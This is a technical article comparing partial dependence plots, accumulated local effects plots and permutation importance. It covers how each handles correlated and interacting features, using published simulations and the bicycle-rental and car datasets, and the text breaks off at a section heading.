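To compare the accuracy of PD and ALE, a researcher fits one model, computes both curves from it and measures each against a known true effect. This is easiest when the outcome is a sum of one-feature functions, because PD and ALE then have the same estimand (the quantity a plot would show with unlimited data and infinitely fine bins) and can be compared fairly with the same true effect. Both curves still describe the fitted model, so each can only be as accurate as the model is at the points where the method evaluates it.

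### One tree and fifty neural networks

The first test is Apley and Zhu's 100-leaf tree for the outcome x₁ + x₂². The correct curve is a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. Because the outcome has no noise, the tree predicts close to the truth inside the band of data, even though its leaves average two training points each. The ALE curves depend only on that band, and both were close to the correct shapes.

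The PD curves were inaccurate. The tree's overestimates in the upper left corner made the curve for x₁ much too high around x₁ = 0.2. At small x₂, many of the moved points landed in the lower right corner, where the tree's predictions are too low, so the curve for x₂ started too low. In both corners the predictions follow x₂ too closely and x₁ not closely enough, so the PD plots understate the effect of x₁ and overstate that of x₂. This was a single tree, though, and one with a different order of splits could have the opposite errors.

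In the second test, Apley and Zhu added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and fitted a neural network to each of 50 datasets of 200 points. The network had ten hidden nodes, a number they chose by cross-validation. On every run, the ALE curves for both features were close to the true line and parabola. On many runs, the PD curves were too far off to be of much use.

The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, and noise limits even the true function to about 0.972. The held-out rows lie in the same band as the training rows, so cross-validation does not test the networks outside it. An analyst who checked only predictive accuracy would have found nothing wrong, but could have drawn quite different PD plots from two equally accurate networks.

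Apley and Zhu present both results as plots, without an error measure. The differences are large enough to see, but the plots don't show how much accuracy an analyst would lose at correlations weaker than 0.97.

### Bicycle rentals

Apley and Zhu's network for the bicycle data predicts hourly rentals from eleven features, with a cross-validated R² of about 0.90. For feeling temperature (how warm the air feels), the ALE curve rises to a peak at about 26 °C and then falls. The PD curve keeps rising, even past 40 °C.

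To compute the PD curve at 40 °C, the estimator sets the feeling temperature to 40 °C in every row, including those for January nights, and leaves the actual temperature unchanged. The network was never trained on a freezing night that felt like 40 °C, so the PD curve could be wrong here.

Nobody knows the true curve, so Apley and Zhu chose between the ALE and partial dependence curves by "common sense", since people rent fewer bicycles in extreme heat. This is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a simulation.

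One reason is that our common-sense expectations are about warm weather as a whole, while the ALE curve shows the effect of a small change in feeling temperature with actual temperature held fixed. The network can divide the effect of warmth between these two variables in many ways without losing much accuracy. Apley and Zhu don't show the curve for actual temperature, so a reader can't check whether the two curves together make sense.

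The other reason is that the fitted model contains interactions. In the two-way ALE plot for hour and weather, the values span about 110 rentals, nearly as much as the main effect of weather. When features interact, PD and ALE can estimate different quantities, so part of the gap between the two temperature curves could remain even if the model extrapolated perfectly. I think extrapolation is still the more likely explanation for a curve that rises past 40 °C, but we can't separate its effect from that of the interactions in this example.

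ALE's advantage in computing time is much clearer, but its size depends on the model and the code. *Accelerated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025), later retitled *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs*, proposes a third estimator and compares it with PD and ALE. The later version reports timings for all three on a nearest-neighbour model with 2,000 rows and 40 bins. PD took 0.245 seconds and ALE 0.111, so ALE was about twice as fast, although PD needs 20 times as many predictions. Other steps presumably took most of the time, since this model predicts very quickly.

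### Simulations with a score

Chang and Chang's main contribution here is an error measure, the root mean square distance between the estimated and true curves after centring both, averaged over the features. They took four known functions, generated 100 training rows per feature, and added noise whose variance was 10% of the outcome's. They trained a neural network with five hidden units, computed the curves with 40 bins, and repeated the process 50 times.

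The first feature, x₁, was uniform between 0 and 1, and in the independent setting the others were too. In the "low dependence" setting, every other feature was x₁ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and in the "high dependence" setting the standard deviation was 0.05. The labels are misleading, because these noise levels imply correlations with x₁ of about 0.94 and 0.99.

| True function | Independent: PD | Independent: ALE | Correlation 0.94: PD | Correlation 0.94: ALE | Correlation 0.99: PD | Correlation 0.99: ALE |
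|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke (two features) | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.185 | 0.113 | 0.287 | 0.173 |
| Branin (two features) | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.471 | 0.437 | 2.100 | 0.766 |
| x₁² + x₂ | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.762 | 0.248 |
| x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ + x₄x₁ | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.802 | 0.175 |

(Franke and Branin are standard test functions with curved, non-additive surfaces.)

With independent features, partial dependence (PD) is as accurate as ALE or slightly more so. This makes sense because the moved points then stay within the data, and PD averages over all the rows, while ALE averages over only the few in each bin. At a correlation of 0.99, PD's error is between 1.7 and 4.6 times ALE's. At 0.94, ALE is clearly more accurate on three functions, but on the Branin function the confidence intervals overlap.

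ALE also gets worse as the correlation rises. The additive function x₁² + x₂ gives the clearest comparison, because both methods have the same estimand there. ALE's error grows from 0.062 to 0.248, while a flat line for both features would have an error of about 0.29 if the evaluation points cover the range evenly. So at a correlation of 0.99, the ALE curves are much more accurate than the PD curves, which are far worse than a flat line, but they are still inaccurate.

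The likely cause is the model. When x₂ is almost a copy of x₁, 200 noisy rows contain little information about which of the two drives the outcome, and the network may divide the effect between them wrongly, even in the region the data cover. An accurate ALE curve then reproduces that error. Apley and Zhu's refits did better at a correlation of 0.97, but noise made up only about 3% of their outcome's variance, and they tuned their network.

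### What counts as the truth

The other three functions contain interactions, so the true effect of a feature depends on how one averages over the other features. Chang and Chang computed their reference curves as if the features were independent, and in the later version they call the resulting comparison "inherently unfair".

The last function in the table shows how this matters. The local effect of x₁ is x₂ + x₄. Averaged over independent features, it equals 1 everywhere, so the reference is a straight line with slope 1. In the correlated data, x₂ and x₄ are both close to x₁, so the average local effect near a given x₁ is about 2x₁, and the exact ALE curve is x₁² plus a constant. A perfect ALE estimate would therefore still have an error of about 0.04 against these references, averaged over the four features. The exact PD curve of the true function is the same straight line as the reference.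 ALE has the lower error in the table even though the reference favours PD, which makes the result more convincing as evidence about extrapolation. The result gives little guidance on which curve an analyst should want.

Chang and Chang also tested functions with six and eight features, using a Gaussian process, a smooth model known to extrapolate badly. ALE's errors were again lower than PD's, at 0.0038 against 0.0131, 0.064 against 0.105, and 0.692 against 0.828. They measured these errors against a PD plot computed on randomly sampled data, because the exact effects were hard to obtain.

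In the later version, Chang and Chang avoided the problem by using six additive functions, and the results were much closer. They used a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the outcomes of the closest training points. PD was more accurate on all six functions when the features were independent. ALE was more accurate on three at low dependence and on four at high dependence.

PD may do so much better here than with a neural network because a nearest-neighbour model can't produce extreme values in the empty corners. In the diagonal example, the training points closest to (0.3, 0.88) lie around (0.59, 0.59), so the model would predict about 0.94, close to the correct 1.07. The trees discussed earlier could predict anything from 0.39 to 1.65 there. If this explanation is right, the advantage of ALE depends on how badly the particular model extrapolates, not on correlation alone.

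### The untested middle

These simulations test correlations of 0 and 0.94 but nothing in between. PD is more accurate at 0 and ALE usually is at 0.94, so the ranking changes at some point that the tests don't identify. Many real pairs of features fall in this gap. In a car dataset that Chang and Chang use as an illustration, horsepower and acceleration have a correlation of −0.69. The ALE and PD curves for these features differ, and Chang and Chang suspect that PD is less reliable. They also warn, in the later version, that such differences can't show which method is more accurate, because the true effects are unknown. The same warning applies to the bicycle data.

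The correlated datasets are also unusually simple. Every feature is x₁ plus a little noise, so all the points lie near a single line, and changing x₁ alone quickly moves a point far from it. The largest simulation here has eight features, so these results don't show whether PD would do better or worse on a table with fifty features, each moderately dependent on several others.

Chang and Chang's own estimator gives some indication of how much ALE could still be improved. ALE moves each point to the edges of its bin. Their method puts a small cube around each point, evaluates the model at all the corners, fits a linear function to these predictions, and multiplies the slope by the width of the bin. Averaging over more predictions should reduce noise, but in the neural network simulations the method's confidence interval overlapped with ALE's in ten of the twelve settings. Most of the gain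 over PD seems to come from staying near the data, which both methods do. The cube also has 2ᴰ corners for D features, so computing the curves for eight features takes 256 predictions per point, compared with 16 for ALE.

### How far do the curves move when something changes?

An analyst might also want a curve that doesn't change much when the data or the model changes slightly. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derived upper limits on this movement for both methods. Suppose the model stays fixed and the distribution of the data shifts. Then the curves at a value x can move by at most

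PD: 2B · d

ALE: 2L · (x − x_min) · d*

where B is the largest absolute prediction, L is the fastest rate at which the prediction can change with its inputs, and x_min is the lower end of the feature's range. The quantity d measures how much the distribution of the other features has shifted, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). For ALE, d* is the same measure applied to the other features among points with a given x, at the value of x where the shift is largest.

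The limit on how far the ALE curve can move grows from left to right because the curve is a running sum, so a changed slope at a low value affects everything after it. For a model that predicts a probability (B = 1), a shift of 0.05 can move the PD curve by at most 0.1. If the prediction changes by at most 0.05 per year of age and d* is also 0.05, the ALE curve can move by up to 0.3 at the end of a 60-year range. For a decision tree, the ALE limit doesn't exist because the tree's predictions jump, which makes L infinite.

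These are worst cases, so a looser limit doesn't mean that ALE moves more in practice. Baniecki and colleagues tested altered data, using random noise and an algorithm that searched for the most damaging changes, but they compared only PD and M plots, not ALE. PD was more stable on average. The result for M plots doesn't necessarily extend to ALE. Both methods average over nearby points only, but ALE averages differences in predictions, and the parts of the prediction that cancel in a difference can't make it unstable.

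Their experiments on altered models do include ALE. They added random noise to the weights of three-layer neural networks trained on six datasets, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. They repeated this 20 times and measured how far each kind of curve moved. ALE curves often moved much less than PD curves and M plots.

Baniecki and colleagues count this as a failure. On a dataset of credit applicants, adding noise to the network's last layer reduced its accuracy from 75% to 57%, and adding it to all three layers reduced accuracy to about 50%. An explanation should change when the model's accuracy falls this far. The test is limited, however, because an ALE curve that is nearly flat both before and after the noise is added should change very little. Baniecki and colleagues also computed ALE from derivatives rather than from differences between bin edges, and earlier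 research had found that derivative-based explanations of single predictions change little under the same test.

Stable curves were a good sign in Apley and Zhu's 50 refits, where the networks agreed near the data and the true curve was known, but they are a bad sign when the model has stopped working. Neither experiment covers the common case of a sound model and a small sample. In later simulations of that case, Heiß and colleagues found that ALE was particularly sensitive to the number of rows.

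## What does an ALE curve mean when features interact?

A PD curve and an ALE curve can disagree even when the model is exactly right everywhere, including in regions with no data. PD averages the effect of a feature over all the rows, while ALE averages it over only the rows near each point of the curve. If x₁ has the same effect in every row, the choice of rows makes no difference. But if x₁ interacts with x₂, its effect varies from row to row, and if the two features are also correlated, rows with a low x₁ tend to have different effects from rows with a high x₁. PD and ALE then estimate different quantities, so more data or a better model won't make the curves agree.

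### A product of two features

The simplest example comes from Apley and Zhu. The model is f = x₁x₂, and both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation ρ. The PD curve for x₁ is

PD₁(x₁) = E[x₁X₂] = x₁ E[X₂] = 0

which is a flat line at every correlation. For the ALE curve, the local effect of x₁ is the derivative ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂. Among points with X₁ = z, the average of X₂ is ρz, a standard property of the normal distribution. Accumulating ρz up to x₁ gives ½ρx₁² plus a constant, and since X₁² has mean 1, the centred curve is

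ALE₁(x₁) = ½ρ(x₁² − 1)

With ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve is U-shaped, with a value of 1.35 at x₁ = −2, −0.45 at 0 and 1.35 again at 2. With ρ = −0.9, the U is upside down. With ρ = 0, the curve is flat and matches the partial dependence (PD) curve.

Neither curve shows how the prediction changes for any single row. A row's prediction is a straight line in x₁, with slope 1.5 if x₂ = 1.5 and slope −1.5 if x₂ = −1.5. PD averages these slopes over all rows, so they cancel, while ALE averages them over rows with similar x₁. At ρ = 0.9, rows around x₁ = 2 have an x₂ of about 1.8, so a small increase in x₁ raises their predictions, and around x₁ = −2 the same increase lowers them.

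One way to compare the curves is by how well they reproduce the model's predictions on the data. The sum of the mean prediction and the two features' ALE curves has an R² of 1 − (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.98 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.55 at ρ = 0.5. The two PD curves are flat, so they give an R² of 0. So when the correlation is high, the ALE curves summarize this model's behavior near the data well.

The one-way ALE curves absorb most of the interaction. For the model x₁x₂, Apley and Zhu's two-way ALE surface is x₁x₂ − ½ρ(x₁² + x₂²), and at ρ = 0.9 its variance over the data is only 2% of the variance of the predictions. An analyst looking at the surface near the data might conclude that the features barely interact, although the model is purely an interaction.

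### Grömping's linear model

In March 2020, Grömping used this difference between the estimands as the basis of a case against ALE. The test model is

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

with normal features. The first has mean 10 and variance 4, the second has mean 50 and variance 25, and their correlation is −0.9, 0 or 0.9. The curves of interest are those for x₂, whose local effect is −0.5 + 0.1x₁.

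PD averages this effect over all rows, where x₁ has mean 10, so the slope is 0.5 and the curve is 210 + 0.5x₂ at every correlation.

ALE uses the mean of x₁ among rows with a given x₂. At a correlation of −0.9, this mean is 28 − 0.36x₂, so the ALE curve has slope 2.3 − 0.036x₂ and equals 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂² plus a constant. At a correlation of 0.9, the mean is −8 + 0.36x₂, and the curve is −1.3x₂ + 0.018x₂² plus a constant. At zero correlation, ALE gives the same straight line as PD.

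The table gives the slopes of the curves at the mean of x₂ and at two standard deviations on either side, with M plots for comparison.

| Curve for x₂ | Correlation | Slope at x₂ = 40 | Slope at x₂ = 50 | Slope at x₂ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | any | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ALE | −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| ALE | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| M plot | −0.9 | −0.94 | −1.66 | −2.38 |
| M plot | 0.9 | 1.94 | 2.66 | 3.38 |

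The PD curve and both ALE curves each rise by 10 between 40 and 60, but they differ in where the rise happens. In the first half of the interval, the ALE curve rises by 6.8 when the correlation is −0.9 and by only 3.2 when it is 0.9.

Grömping simulated 2,000 rows for each correlation and fitted a linear model that included the product term. The PD and ALE curves from this model matched the formulas almost perfectly, so these differences are not estimation errors.

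### Should a main effect depend on the correlation?

Grömping argues that the shape of an ALE curve should not depend on the correlation between the features. Analysts usually start with main-effect plots, before they know whether the features interact, so the plots have to make sense in either case. The function f is the same at all three correlations, but its ALE curve bends in opposite directions at two of them and is straight at the third. Partial dependence (PD) doesn't have this problem. Its slope is also the slope that x₂ would get in a linear regression without the product term, which fits the data nearly as well as a regression with it (an R² of 94.4% against 96.2% at a correlation of −0.9).

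Grömping then compares ALE with M plots. The M plot for x₂ contains a quadratic term that comes from the interaction and the correlation, and the ALE curve contains exactly half of that term. In this view, both methods wrongly let in the effects of correlated features, M plots through the predictions and ALE through local changes. Grömping concludes that ALE plots are "defective" and that PD plots are the only conceptually convincing kind.

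Apley and Zhu had already defended this behaviour in their 2019 version. They doubt that main effects mean much when features are dependent and interact strongly. For f = x₁x₂, they see no clear reason to prefer a flat line to the U-shaped curve. When x₁ and x₂ have a strong positive correlation, the local effect of x₁ is negative below zero and positive above it, as in a quadratic relationship, so the U may even be more revealing. They call the debate "largely academic", because an analyst shouldn't interpret main effects "in a vacuum" when interactions are strong and has to look at two-way effects too.

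Grömping answers that the same reasoning could excuse M plots, but this goes too far. Unlike an M plot, an ALE curve can't slope for a feature that the model ignores, because that feature's local effect is zero in every row. Everything in an ALE curve comes from terms of f that contain the plotted feature. The term 0.1x₁x₂ contains both features, and the formula doesn't determine how much of it belongs to each. The M plot slopes in the table also vary much more, between −2.38 and 3.38, while the ALE slopes stay between 0.14 and 0.86, around the PD slope of 0.5.

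The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* says that ALE's way of dividing the interaction isn't necessarily wrong, but that ALE's mismatch with a linear model's coefficients is unintuitive. PD doesn't match them either. Its slope for x₂ is 0.5, while the coefficient is −0.5, because the coefficient is the slope at x₁ = 0, five standard deviations below the mean of x₁.

PD curves also depend on the data. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that explain why an average outcome differs between two groups, such as the patients of two hospitals. Its example again uses f = x₁x₂, with independent features. The means of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 in the first population, and 0 and μ in the second. The ALE curve for x₁ is flat in the first population and equals μx₁ in the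 second. An analyst comparing the curves could conclude that x₁ has a different effect on the outcome in the second population, when only the mix of cases has changed. Quintero and colleagues direct this criticism at ALE and a related decomposition, but the PD curve for x₁ is x₁ times the mean of x₂, so it changes in the same way.

Both PD and ALE curves depend on the average of the other features in the data, but only ALE also depends on how that average changes with x₁. PD suits someone who can set x₂ independently of x₁, as an engineer might set temperature and pressure separately, provided the model is reliable for the new combinations. ALE is better for describing how the model treats cases like those in the data.

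An interaction can change a feature's ALE curve. In Grömping's model, the curve for x₂ would be a straight line with slope −0.5 at every correlation if there were no product term. The manual of an R package for ALE, *Package ‘ale’* (2026), nevertheless states that ALE values "are not affected by the presence or absence of interactions". This is correct only for the decomposition as a whole, in the sense that the mean and the ALE effects of all orders add up to f.

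Because there is no agreed estimand, there is also no reliable benchmark of main effects for general non-additive functions, as Chang and Chang write.

### Multiplicative recovery

PD and ALE both recover additive effects. PD has a similar property for products, which ALE shares only when the features are independent. Suppose f = g(x₁)h(x₂). The PD curve is

PD₁(x₁) = g(x₁) E[h(X₂)]

so it has the shape of g, up to a constant factor, however strongly the features depend on each other. The slope of the ALE curve is g′(x₁) E[h(X₂) | X₁ = x₁]. If the features are independent, the expectation is a constant and the curve is again g times a constant, apart from centring. If they are dependent, the expectation changes with x₁ and distorts the shape.

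For example, if f = x₁x₂ again but x₂ has a mean of 1, the PD curve becomes x₁, a straight line with slope 1. The ALE curve is x₁ + ½ρ(x₁² − 1). At ρ = 0.9 its slope is 1 + 0.9x₁, so it falls where x₁ is below about −1.1, because most rows with such a low x₁ have a negative x₂.

Grömping considers multiplicative recovery an advantage of PD. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), a paper on attacks that manipulate PD plots, also lists the property and cites Grömping for the view that PD is conceptually sounder than ALE. Apley and Zhu accept the mathematics but question whether the property is desirable when the features are dependent.

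The property is also weaker than it sounds, because the constant factor can be zero or negative. In the original example, x₂ has mean 0, so the PD curve is x₁ multiplied by zero, which is a flat line. A negative factor flips g upside down.

If all predictions are positive, computing the ALE curve on their logarithm avoids the problem. The logarithm of g(x₁)h(x₂) is log g(x₁) + log h(x₂), which is additive, so the curve recovers log g at any correlation. This helps when the analyst already suspects a product, for instance because a two-way plot shows that one feature's effect grows in proportion to the level set by another.

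### The same comparison with random forests

The formulas above assume that f is right everywhere. Grömping also fitted random forests of 1,000 trees to the simulated rows. One version could use only one randomly chosen feature at each split, and the other could use either feature.

Both forests had an R² of 95.3% on the training data at a correlation of −0.9, nearly as good as the correct linear model's 96.2%. The mean squared error on a regular grid covering the whole plane, including the empty corners, was 0.04 for the linear model, 133 for the forest with two candidate features and 336 for the forest with one. The forests fit the training data almost equally well, so that fit could not have shown which forest was better.

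With uncorrelated features, PD and ALE curves from both forests were close to the correct line, except near the ends of the range. With correlated features, the curves mostly differed from each other and from their own targets, especially at −0.9.

Grömping examines the worst forest in detail, the one with a single candidate feature and a correlation of −0.9, using individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows the prediction for one row as one feature varies over its whole range and the row's other features stay fixed. A PD curve is the average of all the ICE curves. In this forest, each ICE curve rises slightly near the row's actual x₂ and falls elsewhere. At any given x₂, only a minority of the curves are rising, so the PD curve is almost flat, with a decline at both ends. ALE adds up only the rising stretches near the data. Its slope is roughly that of the true model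 in the middle of the range, and the curve declines slightly towards the ends.

ALE did better than PD here, even when judged against the PD target of 0.5x₂. Grömping suspects that forests make ALE's conceptual problem less visible because they tend to be flat in the corners and miss the interaction there, but is still not confident that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable. The simulation used only one dataset per correlation, but it suggests that the objection to ALE matters most for models that extrapolate well, and an analyst can use PD with those models.

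### Separate curves for separate groups

A single curve can't show how one feature's effect depends on another feature, whichever rows it averages over. Zhu and Apley illustrate this with two models, f = x₁ + x₂ and f = x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), with independent features uniform between 0 and 1. In the second model the slope of x₁ is 2x₂, so it ranges from 0 to 2 depending on the row. The average slope is 1 in both models, so they have the same ALE curves and the same PD curves.

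Their remedy is to postpone the averaging. They split 30 points into five bins of six, rank the local effects in each bin by x₂, and join effects of the same rank across the bins. This gives six "path" curves instead of one. For the first model all six coincide, and for the second they fan out. With more than two features there is no natural ranking, so they need an algorithm to choose the paths.

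Grömping proposes a stratified PD plot, which divides the rows into groups by a correlated feature and averages the ICE curves within each group. Each group's curve covers only the values of the plotted feature that occur in that group, which also limits extrapolation. For the worst forest, Grömping split the rows into quarters by x₁. The curves for x₂ rose in the top three quarters and fell slightly in the bottom one. The true model's average slope in the bottom quarter is about 0.25, so the forest's curve slopes the wrong way there. But the plot shows that the effect is smallest where x₁ is low, which isn't visible in a flat PD curve.

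Grömping also applied the method to fuel economy data on 392 cars, where engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. The random forest's predicted miles per gallon fell as displacement rose, most steeply for the fifth of cars with the lowest horsepower and hardly at all for the fifth with the highest. Grömping prefers such plots to two-way PD plots for highly correlated features because they show more clearly which parts of the curves are supported by data.

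On the same cars, PD and ALE curves for the whole dataset were fairly similar, except that a linear model with hand-picked interactions gave a PD curve for horsepower that differed from its own ALE curve and from both of the forest's curves. This is probably because the linear model predicts large interaction effects for extreme combinations, such as high horsepower with a small engine. These predictions affect PD but not ALE.

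ALE curves can also be drawn separately for each group. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* plots the effect of body mass on the predicted probability that a penguin is female, first for all penguins and then for each species. The separate curves show a clear cut-off weight for each species, which the overall curve blurs. Choosing the groups is harder when several features interact at once. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that complex interactions make clear patterns difficult to see, even in colour-coded ICE curves.

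Grömping also uses ALE to approximate PD quickly. If the analyst shuffles the plotted feature among the rows and computes the ALE curve from the shuffled table, the feature is no longer correlated with the others, and the curve estimates the same quantity as PD. This is as fast as computing an ordinary ALE curve, but the extrapolation problem returns. A PD curve is therefore, up to a constant, the ALE curve for a population in which the plotted feature is independent of all the others.

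The two-way ALE plots that Apley and Zhu recommend are another way to see an interaction. In their bicycle rental data, the plot for hour and weather, with the main effects added back, shows that worse weather lowers predicted rentals most during rush hours, when rentals are highest. Apley and Zhu suggest that a product of the two effects might describe the model better than a sum.

Zhu and Apley suggest checking whether one-way and two-way plots are enough by adding the mean and all the one-way and two-way ALE effects for each row, then comparing the total with the model's prediction. If the differences vary very little compared with the predictions, interactions among three or more features are negligible. If they vary substantially, the plots leave out an important part of the model.

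### Reading the curve from left to right

When living area is highly correlated with other features, an ALE curve that rises from 30 m² to 200 m² does not describe how the predicted price of a house changes as the house grows. Apley and Zhu warn against this reading for both ALE and PD plots. It is wrong even if f is perfectly additive, because enlarging a two-room flat to 200 m² without adding a room takes it far outside the data envelope.

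An ALE curve is best read one small step at a time. Apley and Zhu illustrate this with an additive model in which the feature's effect is x², using ten equal bins between 0 and 1. The average change in the prediction is 0.01 across the first bin, 0.03 across the second, and so on up to 0.19 across the last. These ten changes are the results. Adding them up gives a curve from 0 to 1 that is easier to read, but each step describes different rows, from those with low values of the feature at the first step to those with high values at the last.

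Without an interaction, the accumulated curve has the shape of the feature's effect, by additive recovery, though this may hold only within the data envelope. With an interaction, adding up the steps can mislead even about the model's formula. In Grömping's model at a correlation of −0.9, the ALE curve rises by 10 as x₂ goes from 40 to 60. A typical row with x₂ = 40 has x₁ = 13.6, and raising x₂ to 60 with x₁ fixed raises its prediction by 17.2. A typical row with x₂ = 60 has x₁ = 6.4, and at that x₁ the same change in x₂ raises the prediction by only 2.8. The curve is much more accurate over small steps. From 40 to 41 it rises by 0.84, and the prediction for the typical row at 40 rises by 0.86.

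*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* says that interpreting the effect across intervals is "not permissible" when features are strongly correlated, because each interval uses different rows. The page *ALE (Accumulated Local Effects)* in the documentation for PiML, a Python toolbox, also advises interpreting the plot locally for each interval. Its explanation is partly wrong, since it says that moving a feature from one interval to another leads to unreliable ALE values, but the ALE computation never moves a row out of its interval. The curve can be accurate, but a reader's inference from it about a row that crosses many intervals is unreliable.

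Taken literally, the advice would leave little use for the accumulated curve. A reader can still compare its steepness in different places and see, for instance, that the predicted price rises faster with area among small homes than among large ones. But this comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from area itself or from other features of the homes in each range, such as the number of rooms. The difference comes from area if its effect is additive, but it may come from the number of rooms if the two features interact.

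According to the chapter, when two features are very strongly correlated, it only makes sense to study changes in both together. If two columns record almost the same quantity, as temperature and feeling temperature do in the bicycle data, one rarely changes by a large amount without the other.

### Causal readings

An ALE curve describes the fitted function. An analyst needs further assumptions to infer from it what would happen in the world if someone changed a feature.

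Zhu and Apley borrow an example about scurvy from the causal inference literature. A model that predicts scurvy in sailors from citrus consumption alone would show a protective effect of citrus, but boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling destroys vitamin C. An ALE curve would describe the model correctly, but it would still be wrong to conclude that any citrus juice works. Adding vitamin C as a feature would probably have improved understanding. Zhu and Apley say that methods like theirs measure "direct effects" on f, meaning the effect of a feature while the model's other inputs stay the same. These effects are useful for deciding what to investigate next.

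*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* reports a 2021 result by Zhao and Hastie that a PD plot estimates the causal effect of a feature if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. Roughly, the other features must account for every common cause of the plotted feature and the outcome, and the plotted feature must not cause any of them. The model must also be accurate wherever PD evaluates it, including at unrealistic inputs such as a ten-room villa with an area of 30 m².

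If the same criterion holds, each step of an ALE curve estimates the average causal effect of a small change in the feature for the cases in that bin. The model needs to be accurate only near the data for this estimate. When features interact, the sum of many steps isn't the effect of any single intervention, because each step is averaged over a different group of cases.

The criterion fails whenever a feature affects the prediction through another feature in the model. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) distinguishes the direct dependence of a prediction on a feature from the total dependence, which includes the changes that feature causes in other features. It shows that the two curves can differ in kind as well as in size. For example, an owner who adds 20 m² to a house usually adds a room too. PD and ALE both hold the number of rooms fixed, so neither gives the predicted gain from the extension.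 To calculate it, the owner would have to change both columns and run the new row through the model.

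## How does ALE compare with permutation importance?

Permutation importance gives each feature one number, the rise in the model's error after the analyst shuffles that feature's column. An ALE curve shows the direction and shape of the feature's effect on the predictions, and calculating it doesn't require the true outcomes. For feeling temperature in the bicycle data, a permutation score could show that the network relies on the feature, but not that predicted rentals peak at about 26 °C.

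ALE and permutation importance can differ on whether a feature matters. Suppose a random forest has learned a spurious pattern from a column of random numbers. Its predictions change with that column, so the ALE curve isn't flat. But the pattern doesn't help predict held-out rows, so shuffling the column there barely changes the error, and the permutation importance is close to zero.

Analysts use both ALE and permutation importance to decide which features deserve attention. The variance of an ALE curve can serve as an importance score, which makes it a direct alternative to permutation importance. The two differ most when features are correlated.

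### How shuffling inflates the scores of correlated features

For feature j, the score is

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between outcome and prediction. Shuffling draws each new value from the feature's marginal distribution, as a PD plot does. In the diagonal example, about three quarters of the shuffled points leave the band around the data, and the score depends on whatever the model predicts there.

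In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (first titled *Please Stop Permuting Features*), Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) measured how extrapolation distorts permutation importance, using simulated data with known feature weights. They simulated 2,000 rows with ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, with a weight of 1 for x₁ to x₅, 0 for x₆, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x₇ to x₁₀. All the features were independent except x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of 0.9 in one version of the simulation.

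For a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's expected permutation importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. The weights therefore give the correct ranking. With independent features, linear models, random forests and neural networks all reproduced this ranking. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still reproduced it, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight. They also often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉, which has a larger weight.

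Hooker and colleagues then lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the number of rows. With few rows, even a weak correlation raised the pair above features with a weight of 1. More data removed this effect when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong. Counting from the least important feature, the pair's average rank should have been 4. At strong correlations it never fell below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

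Both features gain importance in a forest partly because they are positively correlated, which strengthens their joint signal and leads the trees to split more on at least one of them. Extrapolation alone doesn't explain both gains, because a tree that substitutes x₁ for x₂ in the empty corners, or the reverse, could just shift importance from one to the other.

An analyst who repeatedly drops the least important feature could therefore discard features that are more useful and keep both x₁ and x₂, even though each adds little once the other is in the model.

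### The alternatives that Hooker and colleagues favour

Hooker and colleagues recommend either drawing more realistic replacement values or training a new model. They compare four scores:

- Conditional permutation draws new values of xⱼ from its distribution given the row's other features, and keeps the model.
- Drop-and-relearn removes the column, trains a new model and measures how much worse it is.
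- Permute-and-relearn shuffles the column before training the new model, which keeps the number of columns the same.
- Condition-and-relearn replaces the column with conditional draws and then trains the new model.

With squared error, all four methods estimate, up to a constant factor, the accuracy that xⱼ adds beyond what the other features provide. In simulations with 200 rows, they also ranked the features in the same order for forests, networks and linear models.

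Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest on 14 features of the bicycle data to predict the logarithm of hourly rentals. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant under permute-and-relearn, probably because the retrained forest can use feeling temperature instead.

Relearning can still make irrelevant features look important. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added noise features, each with a correlation of 0.7 with one of the original features but no effect of its own on the outcome. A significance test at the 5% level should declare such features important about 5% of the time. With permute-and-relearn, the test did so far more often in many settings, especially when there were many noise features. With conditional draws, the rate stayed near 5%, so they call condition-and-relearn "essentially the gold standard".

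All four alternatives need at least one more model, either to predict the outcome again or to describe how xⱼ depends on the other features. In the simulations, the conditional distribution had a known formula, which is rarely true of real data. Strobl and colleagues' 2008 version for random forests doesn't need the formula because it shuffles xⱼ only among rows with similar values of the correlated features. But Zhu and Apley point out that with many correlated features, these groups must be wide to contain enough rows, so the shuffled points may still fall outside the data envelope.

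### What conditioning does to a linear model
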